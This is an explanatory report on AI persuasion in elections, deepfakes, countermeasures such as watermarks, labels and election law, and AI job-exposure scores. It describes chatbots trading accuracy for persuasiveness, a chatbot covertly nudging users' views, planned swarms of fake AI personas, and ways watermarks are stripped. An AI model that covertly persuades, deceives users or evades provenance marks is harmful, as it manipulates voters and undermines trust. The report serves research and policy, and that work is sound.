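| Experiments | Sample | Immediate shift | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, candidates | Over 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles | Up to 3.9 points in the US, about 10 in Canada and Poland | About a third after a month in the US |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, policy issues | British adults, in more than 91,000 conversations | 9.4 points on average | 36 to 42 per cent after a month, for GPT-4o |
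| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, policy issues | 2,782 people who answered a later survey | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

#### Persuasion and accuracy

In the 2025 experiments on policy issues, 81 per cent of the models' factual claims were accurate, but the settings that made a model more persuasive usually made it less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. Lin's team also found errors, and Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more of them.

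False claims aren't necessarily more persuasive than true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims seems to matter more than their accuracy. A model that makes many claims gives people more reasons to agree, but it may also run out of well-supported claims to make.

#### Reducing false beliefs

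Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which conversations with chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. A change of that size would make someone in the middle of the group more sceptical than about two thirds of it.

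The best-known of these experiments, by Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024), suggests that the quality of the evidence mattered. Simon and Altay (2025) point out in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the chatbot did not reduce belief in real conspiracies, such as the CIA's secret MK Ultra programme. But researchers have also used chatbots to persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories, so good evidence helps but isn't essential.

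### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could get British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral subject. These figures are percentages of people, unlike the points on an opinion scale above.

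A chatbot's effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with its effect on the number of signatures collected. Factual arguments about the issue changed opinions the most but collected the fewest signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

Studies of opinion may therefore miss AI's ability to get supporters to act, which in an election could mean getting them to vote. But voting takes more effort than signing a petition at the end of a paid survey, which takes a minute or two, and it usually happens long after the conversation with the AI.

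### Persuasion in ordinary use

Experiments like these overstate what a campaign could achieve. Researchers pay participants to hold the conversation, but voters can ignore it. Participants also usually hear only one side. If equal numbers of Trump and Harris voters had talked to the other side's chatbot in Lin's American experiment, the average shift would have been only 1.2 points towards Harris, because the two effects partly cancel. Researchers also take their main measurement within minutes, before the effect can fade.

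To test how much difference ordinary use makes, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions. One argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an unmodified version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

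After eight weeks, the hidden persuasion had shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a plausible range from −1.6 to 3.7. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the open conversation's effect was about ten times as large as that of the hidden persuasion (0.36 versus 0.034 standard deviations).

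Lack of exposure explains only part of this gap. About 40 per cent of the people assigned to the hidden persuasion never saw the chatbot mention basic income, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Adjusting for this doubles the effect to 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's. The rest of the gap is probably because the hidden message was weaker and its effect had more time to fade. The hidden version devoted a median of 54 words to basic income in each relevant conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and the open conversation took place just before the final questions.

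A company that controlled a popular chatbot could try harder to persuade users, but they might notice. Even the restrained version in this experiment led participants to rate the chatbot as more biased and less worth recommending. But other features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which many Americans have no firm view.

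The experiment also does not show what a campaign could achieve by contacting voters openly. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that American campaigns have begun experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters. The effect of these messages will depend heavily on how many recipients reply.

### The sceptics' case

Simon and Altay argue that AI influenced the 2024 elections less than commentators thought, mainly because mass persuasion of any kind is hard. Candidates and interest groups spent more than $15 billion on that year's American elections, yet good studies find political advertising has little effect. One analysis of 49 field experiments put the average effect of campaign contact on candidate choice in general elections at zero. In another study, about 1.7 million voters received an average of 754 adverts each over eight months, with minimal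 effect.

Voters also have party loyalties, identities and economic interests that a new piece of content rarely changes. Most get their political news from a few familiar sources, and any new message has to compete for their attention. Simon and Altay doubt that tailoring messages to individuals will overcome these obstacles, and the experiments support their view. Giving models information about the person added only about 0.4 points in the 2025 study of policy issues. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

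Conversations persuade more than adverts do, so evidence about adverts may be a poor guide to their effects. Simon and Altay accept that chatbots can be persuasive, but expect campaigns to struggle to get people to talk to a chatbot. The field experiment, published over a year later, fits that prediction.

They are less convincing when they infer from news studies that people are hard to fool. A review covering 194,000 participants in 40 countries found that people are good at telling true news from false. But checking a dozen statistics during a conversation is harder than doubting a headline. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied.

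The sceptics' explanation of 2024 may also become less reliable as habits change. In a survey they cite, only 7 per cent of people used generative AI for political news. By the American midterms of November 2026, about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and some chatbots recommended candidates, according to McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Requests for voting recommendations still seem rare. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections and voting made up about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in late September, and requests for a voting recommendation about 0.01 per cent.

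### Hungary's 2026 election

Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, used AI-generated content more heavily than any party had before in an EU country, according to *Hungary's 2026 Election* by Krekó, Demény and colleagues. Its videos showed the horrors of war and portrayed the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, as a puppet of Ukraine's president. Fidesz lost the election to Magyar's party, Tisza.

In a telephone survey of 1,000 adults in late March, 73 per cent reported seeing AI-generated content on social media. Just over half of those who had encountered deepfake videos had been unsure whether a video was real, and 37 per cent said they had mistaken manipulated content for real content. As in the British survey, people could not report fakes they had not recognised.

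The result shows that a party can use AI content heavily, fool many voters and still lose, but it can't show that the content had no effect. If Fidesz would have lost by 10 points without the videos, they might have reduced the defeat to 8 points, or angered voters and increased it to 12, and Fidesz would still have lost. A backlash is plausible, since 90 per cent of respondents found such tools entirely unacceptable in politics, though people can be influenced by a tactic they disapprove of.

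Krekó and colleagues offer several other explanations for the defeat. Voters trusted Magyar more than the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, and Tisza campaigned on health care, education and corruption. Independent journalists challenged the government's claims, and other warnings prepared people for manipulation. Researchers can't separate these causes by studying a single election. Comparing many elections would help, although parties that expect to lose may use more desperate tactics, which would make AI content look less effective than it is. Randomly varying which voters see a campaign's material would provide stronger evidence.

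The effect of a single deepfake is just as hard to judge from election results. A fake video in the 2025 Irish presidential campaign showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing, but she won. Krekó and colleagues suggest that fake audio might have helped Smer, the party that won in Slovakia. Neither victory is good evidence of whether the fake affected the vote.

### Close races and harms other than votes

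A small average effect can still decide a close election. If half of all voters used a chatbot that shifted their votes by 1 percentage point, support would change by 0.5 points and the margin by 1 point. But the estimated 1-point shift in votes is uncertain, and it was for an issue on which many people had no firm view. The effect on a choice between well-known candidates would probably be smaller.

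Some attacks on elections can succeed even though persuasion fades over months. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* warns of last-minute attempts to deter people from voting. A false report that a polling station has closed, for example, has to fool people for only a few hours.

AI could also damage trust without changing many votes. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon worries more about careless use of AI by governments, politicians and news organisations than about persuasive chatbots. This prediction is hard to test because trust in institutions was already low or falling in many countries. Researchers would need to follow the same people over several years and compare those whose newspapers or public services adopted AI with those whose did not.

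Fraud can do harm even if it fools very few people, so the average change in belief is the wrong measure for it. If a criminal sends a million messages and fools one recipient in 10,000, 100 people lose money, whereas a political campaign that changed 100 votes would rarely affect the result. The 2026 comparison with human persuaders let participants donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence. This shows that AI can persuade people to give money, although giving pennies to a respected charity is very different from sending savings to a stranger.

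False health advice can seriously harm one patient without affecting public opinion. Panic depends on timing, because a fake report of an attack could cause a crush or a bank run before anyone corrects it. To judge these harms, researchers need to count the people affected and assess how badly each was harmed.

### Dismissing true evidence as fake

People who know about deepfakes may also reject real evidence, which helps anyone that evidence incriminates. This benefit is called the "liar's dividend", a term from a 2018 academic paper, according to NAB Amplify. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, a claim that photographs of a crowd greeting Harris were fake went viral, although thousands of people had seen the crowd and journalists had taken their own pictures (Atlantic Council, 2024).

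Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. Participants read about a real political scandal or watched a video of it, and some then read a false denial from the politician. The denial raised support for the politician among participants who had read about the scandal, but was largely ineffective among those who had watched the video.

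That difference may shrink as people learn how convincing AI video has become, since the experiments took place before tools for making it were widely available. The results for written stories also show that some of the dividend does not depend on AI, since politicians could call an article "fake news" long before anyone could generate a video of them.

### Coordinated AI personas

Early in 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* about "swarms" of AI personas. They expect that one operator could run many fake users that remember past exchanges, join online communities and work together to make a view look more popular than it is.

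This is a forecast, although some elements of it already exist. In their 2026 comparison of AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations use AI to hold text conversations with the public, and evidence that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. Neither shows that a swarm can avoid detection for long or that it changes what real users believe.

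Experiments with a single chatbot can't show whether a swarm of AI personas would change people's opinions, because a swarm would rely more on apparent agreement among many people than on long arguments. Researchers could test a swarm's effect by inviting volunteers to a private forum, randomly varying how many AI personas support a view, and measuring the volunteers' opinions several weeks later. Finding out how often swarms operate on real platforms would require the platforms' account records.

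## Choosing measures against AI-made misinformation

Measures against AI-made misinformation can apply when someone produces the content, when a platform distributes it, when a person sees or hears it, or afterwards through the law. The right choice depends on the source of the harm. A watermark may help people recognise that an image came from a well-known company's tool, but a propagandist can use a tool that adds none, and a watermark will not correct a chatbot that gives the wrong election date.

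| Where it acts | Measure | What it handles best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Watermarks and signed metadata | Content from large developers' tools | Copying can remove them, and some tools never add them |
| Production | Accuracy duties for chatbots | Questions with an official answer | Little use for disputed claims |
| Distribution | Detectors | Clips that someone has already reported | False alarms |
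| Distribution | Platform labels | AI content from honest users | People treat them as verdicts on truth |
| Reception | Corrections before exposure | Falsehoods that officials can predict | Small to moderate effects |
| Reception | Community fact-checking | Public posts that spread for days | Too slow just before a vote |
| Redress | Election law | Offenders the authorities can identify | Free-speech limits, and it comes too late for lost votes |

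### Marking content at the source

Signed metadata is a record of a file's origin, stored in the file. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). For an image, the record includes the name of the tool that created it and any later edits. The tool calculates a short fingerprint from the image and signs the record with a secret key. Other software can use a matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the image has changed since. A camera can sign a real photograph in the same way.

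The record is stored as metadata in the image file, separate from the picture itself. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) explains that a screenshot therefore doesn't preserve it. Platforms that don't support the standard may also strip the record from uploads. If someone posts a signed AI image on a platform that does this, anyone who later receives a saved copy sees no sign that the record existed. People therefore can't tell from missing metadata whether a picture is real.

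A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. An image generator can adjust pixels too slightly for anyone to notice, and software with the right key may still find the pattern in a screenshot. For text, one method uses a secret key to split the model's vocabulary in half before each token, then makes the model favour one half. Ordinary text would have about 100 favoured tokens in 200. A watermarked text might have 140, which would happen by chance less than once in 10 million. But a 20-token message with the same proportion would have only 14, which would happen by chance about one time in 17, so the method can't reliably identify a short post.

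Rewording a text or heavily editing an image can destroy a watermark, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can delete the code that adds it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has noted that watermarks and metadata often disappear as content moves between platforms, according to Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool*.

#### Accuracy duties for chatbots

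Marking AI-made content does not help when a chatbot gives a false answer to an honest question, because the user already knows that a machine wrote it. A law could require developers to test their chatbots on questions with an official answer, such as voter registration deadlines, and to correct any errors or link to the election office. Full Fact's daily tests found the kind of errors that such testing would catch.

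A general duty to be accurate about politics would be much harder to enforce. A regulator would have to decide which side of a disputed claim was right, and developers might make their chatbots refuse political questions. But the problem extends beyond election dates, because people also use chatbots to check other people's claims. Users of X often ask its chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true. But in 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism found that Grok 3 gave wrong answers to 94 per cent of queries asking it to identify news articles, according to The Debrief. That model is now old, and identifying a news article is a different task from checking a claim.

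### Detecting and labelling content on platforms

Most large platforms rely on users to declare AI content. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn require people to disclose realistic synthetic material, but someone who wants to deceive won't. Several platforms also look for C2PA metadata. Detectors could find some of the AI content that these methods miss, but where AI content is rare, most of their flags may be false alarms.

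Even an accurate label can mislead, because it shows how an image was made, not whether the claim beside it is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested this with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Participants judged news posts that paired true or false claims with AI-made or human-made images. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels, and a third saw some incorrect labels.

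Participants correctly rejected 84.9 per cent of false claims shown with labelled AI images and 82.1 per cent of those shown with unlabelled ones. But labels also made people less likely to believe true claims shown with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims shown with ordinary photographs. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

The second side effect could easily cancel the benefit. Labels would prevent 2.8 mistaken beliefs for every 100 views of a labelled fake. Fact-checkers' counts from the 2024 American election included seven cheap fakes for each AI-made one. If people saw them in that ratio, those 100 views would come with 700 views of cheap fakes, which carry no AI label. If belief in the cheap fakes rose by only 0.4 percentage points, that would add 2.8 mistaken beliefs, as many as the labels prevented.

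Wrong labels can hurt honest publishers too. Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images. Still, 75.7 per cent of the participants who saw labels in the experiment wanted them on real platforms. Platforms could reduce the harm by using labels that describe only the image and putting separate warnings on posts that fact-checkers have found false. Neither step is certain to work, and warnings from fact-checkers can also make unmarked posts look more trustworthy.

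### Correcting people before and after they see a falsehood

The broadest evidence on countermeasures comes from a meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a research consortium based in Switzerland. It pools 60 experimental effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026). Corrective information worked most consistently when people received it before the falsehood. Labels reduced credibility modestly on average, but their effects varied widely with format, design and context.

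The advance corrections described in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) contained brief explanations of how AI generates content, reminders that it makes errors, and prompts to think about accuracy. They reduced the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. A change of that size would make a person of median scepticism more sceptical than about 57 to 67 per cent of their group.

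The two researchers, who both work with the panel, point out that most of the experiments took place in the United States and Western Europe, under controlled conditions. People who read a warning because a researcher asked them to may scroll past it at home.

General warnings may also change what people say about AI without protecting them from a specific falsehood. In two experiments with 1,223 people, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025) found that an advance warning reduced trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce a misleading article's influence on people's reasoning. Debunking the article afterwards did reduce its influence, but only the warning and debunking together eliminated it. These results are compatible with the meta-analysis because it measured a different outcome, how accurate or credible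 people thought the content was. The experiments suggest that an organisation should warn people in advance but keep enough money to correct the specific falsehood when it appears.

Community fact-checking adds corrections to posts after they appear. On X, volunteers propose notes, and the platform displays a note only when contributors who usually disagree rate it helpful. This makes it harder for one political side to control the notes, but agreement takes time. Ben Colman, the head of the detection company Reality Defender, told Biometric Update that notes can't keep up with deepfakes. His company sells a competing solution, but the delay is a real problem in the last days of a campaign. In *No Easy Fix to Countering AI-Generated Visual Disinformation*, Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2026) tested AI labels, fact-check labels and community notes on 1,018 people in the Netherlands and found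 no easy solution.

### The law in December 2026

#### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers, the companies that supply generative AI systems, to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. Deployers, the organisations and professionals who use these systems, must disclose deepfakes. According to the European Commission, they must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Obvious satire and art need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work.

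The EU's delay to the AI Act mostly affects the rules for high-risk systems, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. For Article 50, the regulation only gave providers of systems already on the market four more months to start marking their output. That period ended on 2 December 2026, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. ComplianceHub.Wiki puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

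A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how to comply. According to the European Commission (2026), it had 266 signatories by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Grok's developer, xAI, and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs were not among them. Both companies have the same legal duties as the signatories but must show regulators that their own methods are adequate.

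The bigger gap is that the Act does not count someone as a deployer when their use of AI is personal and non-professional. A supporter who makes a deepfake of a party's opponent at home may therefore have no duty to disclose that it is AI-made, although the party would if it published the same video. Regulators would also struggle to find an anonymous propagandist abroad.

#### China

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies require AI services to put visible labels on content that could confuse the public, and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads and label a post as AI-generated if the metadata confirms it, as possibly AI-generated if only the user says so, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform finds other traces.

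Metadata is useless if nobody reads it, so requiring platforms to look for the marks fixes one of its weaknesses. But the hidden label also identifies the service that made the file, which could help the authorities trace a critic. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe the rules as part of a wider campaign against harmful online content, and in China the government decides what is harmful.

#### American states

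By December 2025, 26 American states had laws that banned political deepfakes or required people to disclose them, according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). Courts have blocked or weakened some of these laws. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case that began with a parody video of Kamala Harris. The first required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content, and the judge found that it conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. The second banned people from distributing such content, and the judge held that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The judge had already temporarily blocked most of the second law in October 2024.

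Montana's law was milder and required disclaimers on negative political adverts with AI-generated content, as MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) explains. A political committee had sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns, and three candidates complained. On 16 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the state from enforcing the law against the committee and its treasurer. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the judge agreed that protecting elections was a compelling interest but found that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and wasn't narrow enough. The order is preliminary, and Montana can still enforce the law against others.

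### The free-speech objection

Opponents of these laws argue that voters should judge political speech, because officials who can punish deception may use that power against their critics. The Montana case supports this concern, since the complaints came from the candidates on the flyers. The state's commissioner later said he would dismiss the complaints, but by then the committee had gone to court. A required disclaimer can also ruin a joke or take up most of a short advert.

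One argument for requiring disclosure instead of banning deepfakes is that voters can judge speech better if they know it is synthetic. But disclosure laws can also fail in court, as Montana's did even though it required only a disclaimer. A law that treated flattering and hostile deepfakes equally would avoid one of the Montana law's faults, but courts might still find it too broad.

A stronger reply concerns lies about *how to vote*. A candidate can't refute a recording that appears hours before the polls open, so the usual remedy of answering false speech with more speech doesn't work. Claims about election dates and identification rules can also be checked against official information, so enforcing the law doesn't require political judgement. In a 2018 case about Minnesota's polling places, the US Supreme Court accepted that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about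 voting requirements and procedures. A law limited to such messages, whether or not AI produced them, has a better chance of surviving a court challenge and covers the falsehoods most likely to keep people from voting. It would leave most deepfakes of candidates to defamation law and public criticism.

### A fake recording two days before a vote

Suppose a county election office has one communications officer and $10,000 to spend. Two days before the vote, a voice message in Spanish, supposedly from the office, begins to circulate in private chat groups. It warns that voters without "verified identification" may face questioning at the polls. Biometric Update describes a similar scenario.

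Before the election, the office should put most of its effort into making its information easy to check. It can publish voting rules on one page, in each language its voters use, and tell people repeatedly that it never announces changes by voice message. Warning voters about a specific trick in advance seems more promising than a general warning about AI. The office also needs names and phone numbers for local radio stations, churches, community groups, the main platforms and the state's lawyers. A few weeks before the election, someone should ask the popular chatbots about local voting rules and report any errors.

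A detector is a poor use of this budget. The office can check the message without one, because it knows the rules and can ask its staff whether anyone recorded it. If the message is false, it makes no difference whether a model or an actor produced it.

On election day, correcting a fake audio message quickly matters more than proving it is fake. Suppose the message reaches 4,000 voters and would keep 5 per cent of them, or 200 people, at home. If a correction reaches half of those 200 in time and convinces 60 per cent of the people it reaches, 60 of them vote after all. If the election office waits for a laboratory to analyse the audio and its correction reaches only a fifth of the 200 in time, only 24 do.

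The correction should state the true rule first, then say that the message is false and did not come from the office. It should not blame AI unless the office is sure that AI was used. A short recording in Spanish from someone the community knows, sent through the same chat groups, will probably reach more of the right people than a post on the county's website. Community notes can't appear in those groups. A public reply makes more sense for a fake that spreads publicly. In 2025, Utah's lieutenant governor, Deirdre Henderson, used X to warn voters about an AI-generated image of election results that someone had posted before the polls closed.

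If the recording instead imitates a candidate talking about policy, the office should leave the reply to the candidate and the press. The office has no special knowledge of what the candidate said, and taking sides could damage trust in the vote count.

**Afterwards**, the office should give investigators the original file, the times it appeared and the accounts that shared it. It can compare turnout in the affected precincts with turnout in similar ones nearby, though a small effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Punishment is uncertain even when the authorities find the culprit. Two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, voters received calls that used an AI copy of President Biden's voice to urge them to save their votes for November. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million, but in 2025 a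 jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

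## Predicting which jobs AI can displace

Predictions of displacement usually start with the tasks that make up a job rather than its title, because AI might take over only some of those tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, may enter invoices, chase late payments and explain the month's figures to a business owner. AI might enter the invoices and draft the payment reminders, while the bookkeeper still explains the figures.

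### Jobs as bundles of tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes several ways technology changes the demand for labour at once. When a machine takes over a task, employers need fewer people for it, which is called the displacement effect. Production also becomes cheaper, so companies may sell more and need more people for the remaining tasks. AI can have a similar effect by making workers faster at the tasks they keep. Technology can also have a reinstatement effect by creating new tasks that people do better than machines, such as checking an AI agent's work.

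These effects don't have to balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. The longer record is more encouraging, as Chandar (2026) notes in *AI and Labor Market Trends* that 60 per cent of employment is in work that did not exist in 1940. But that change took more than 80 years, and the people who lost the old jobs often did not get the new ones.

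### When faster work means fewer workers

Let *A* be the amount a worker produces with AI divided by the amount without it. Each unit then needs 1/*A* as much labour. If labour is the only cost, wages stay the same, and prices follow costs, then the price also falls to 1/*A* of its old level.

The effect on sales depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by about 0.5 per cent. Sales grow by a factor of *A*^*e*, and dividing by *A* gives the change in employment:

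new employment / old employment = *A*^(*e* − 1)

If AI makes workers 1.5 times as productive, employment falls by 18 per cent when *e* is 0.5, stays the same when *e* is 1, and rises by 22 per cent when *e* is 1.5. Payroll processing probably has a low elasticity, because a company doesn't pay its staff more often when the processing gets cheaper. Custom software may have a high one, because many businesses want programs they can't yet afford.

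*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job". In the formula, *A* is then 10, so everyone keeps their job only if sales grow tenfold. At an elasticity of 0.5, employment would fall by 68 per cent.

Some of the simple model's omissions can reverse its prediction. If labour is only half of a product's cost, making workers 1.5 times as productive cuts the price by 17 per cent instead of 33. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls by 12 per cent instead of rising by 22. A company with few competitors might not cut its price at all. If its sales stay the same, it needs a third fewer workers. The model also ignores the cost of the AI, changes in wages, new tasks, and the jobs that customers create elsewhere when they spend what they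 save.

### How researchers score exposure

An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the best-known set. They used O\*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 separately sorted the tasks into three groups:

- E0: a language model could not halve the time the task takes without lowering its quality.
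- E1: a chatbot alone could at least halve the time.
- E2: a language model could at least halve the time, but only with additional software built around it.

An occupation's usual score is the average across its tasks, with an E1 task counted as 1 and an E2 task as 0.5. By this measure, 80 per cent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent in occupations with at least half exposed. Eloundou and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, acknowledge that their raters knew language models well but had little experience of many of the jobs.

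Anthropic instead looks at what people do with its own model, Claude. Its measure of "observed exposure" counts a task if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible and it appears often enough in work-related use. The measure gives full weight to automated use, in which someone hands over a task with little further input, and half weight to "augmentation", in which the person works through the task with Claude or asks for feedback.

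The difference between possible and actual use is large. In computer and mathematical occupations, the 2023 ratings suggest that language models could help with 94 per cent of tasks, but Claude covered only 33 per cent. Some of the gap reflects slow adoption, legal limits and the need for people to check results, and some exists only because Anthropic can't see what people do with other companies' models.

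The balance between automation and complementary use also depends on the product. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77 per cent of business use through its programming interface as automation, compared with about 50 per cent of use on its chatbot site. Even automated use does not necessarily displace anyone, since a translator who hands one document to Claude may use the time saved to work on another.

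### Scoring a paralegal's job

Paralegals prepare documents and research for lawyers. The table scores an imaginary paralegal's week, with illustrative time shares and ratings. The 2026 column assumes an agent that can browse the web and use office software through the paralegal's own accounts.

| Task | Share of time | Rating for a 2023 chatbot | Rating for a 2026 agent | Assumed use of Claude |
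|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft letters and contracts | 30% | E1 | E1 | Automated |
| Research laws and past cases | 20% | E2 | E1 | Complementary |
| Organise case files | 20% | E2 | E1 | None |
| Interview clients and witnesses | 20% | E0 | E0 | None |
| Help lawyers at trial | 10% | E0 | E0 | None |
| **Score** | | **0.50** | **0.70** | **0.40** |

All three scores are for the same paralegal work. The 2023 score is 0.30 for drafting plus half of the 0.40 for research and files. The 2026 score is higher because the agent no longer needs special software for research and files. The observed score is 0.30 for drafting plus half of the 0.20 for research.

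### Why the scores disagree and go out of date

Published scores for real paralegals have also risen. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven AI models re-rate O\*NET tasks for an up-to-date agent, then weighted the models' ratings to fit observed use of Claude. The score for paralegals rose from 0.53 in the GPT-4 ratings of 2023 to 0.86, while the scores for general paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05 and for court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21. The new index changed the rating instructions as well as the technology, and it gives low scores to work done in person or in real time, so the score for court reporters fell even though AI did not become worse at transcribing speech in those three years.

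Much of the disagreement is about how to count tasks that need extra software. The table shows how many millions of Americans work in occupations that score above 0.5, depending on how much those tasks count.

| Credit for tasks that need extra software or image recognition | 2023 ratings | 2026 index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

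The count for 2023 varies more than 13-fold without any change in what AI can do. Mouchel and colleagues argue that how much credit to give cannot be determined from data, because it depends on how far "exposure" should include software nobody has built yet. A government that uses such scores to decide who gets retraining should therefore check whether the same occupations qualify under other weights.

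Exposure indices can look more consistent than they are. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. Its scores have a correlation of about 0.91 with those of Eloundou and colleagues (1 would be perfect agreement). Without the tasks it rules out as physical, the correlation drops to about 0.4. Both indices give low scores to physical work such as roof repair, but they differ much more on which office jobs are most exposed. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) has a negative correlation with several indices from before ChatGPT, so occupations that score high on it tend to score low on those earlier indices.

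Some newer measures also depend on old ratings. Anthropic's observed exposure measure assigns a score of zero to any task classed as E0 in the 2023 ratings, however often people now use Claude for it.

### From exposure to job loss

If AI halves the time for 70 per cent of the imaginary paralegal's work, the same output takes 65 per cent of the hours, and *A* is about 1.54. By the simple formula, the number of paralegals falls by 19 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5 and rises by 24 per cent at 1.5. The exposure score is 0.70 either way, so we can't tell from it whether employment will grow or shrink.

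*AI & Jobs*, the advocacy group TechEquity's review of 28 widely cited studies, similarly criticises exposure research for assuming that employers will replace workers whenever AI can do their tasks, and for treating tasks as separate when they often depend on one another. A law firm that drafts contracts twice as fast, for example, may need to spend more hours checking them. Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Lichtenberg, expects supervision and verification to take up a growing share of work as AI shrinks the core tasks.

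Jobs with low scores can also be displaced. A court reporter has to sit through the hearing and so can't do the work in half the time, which helps explain the job's low 2026 score. But a court could still replace the reporter with a recording and transcription software.

Exposure scores are still useful for choosing which occupations to watch. Anthropic found that for every 10-percentage-point increase in observed exposure, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 percentage points less employment growth between 2024 and 2034. The 2023 ratings alone did not correlate with these projections. This only weakly supports observed exposure as a measure, because it compares one prediction with another.

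### Why beginners may be affected first

Averages for a whole occupation may hide a difference between its junior and senior workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) suggest in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that AI replaces codified knowledge more easily than tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach, such as accounting rules or the syntax of a programming language, and it makes up much of a new graduate's advantage. Tacit knowledge comes from experience, as when a senior accountant senses that a client's figures are odd before being able to explain why.

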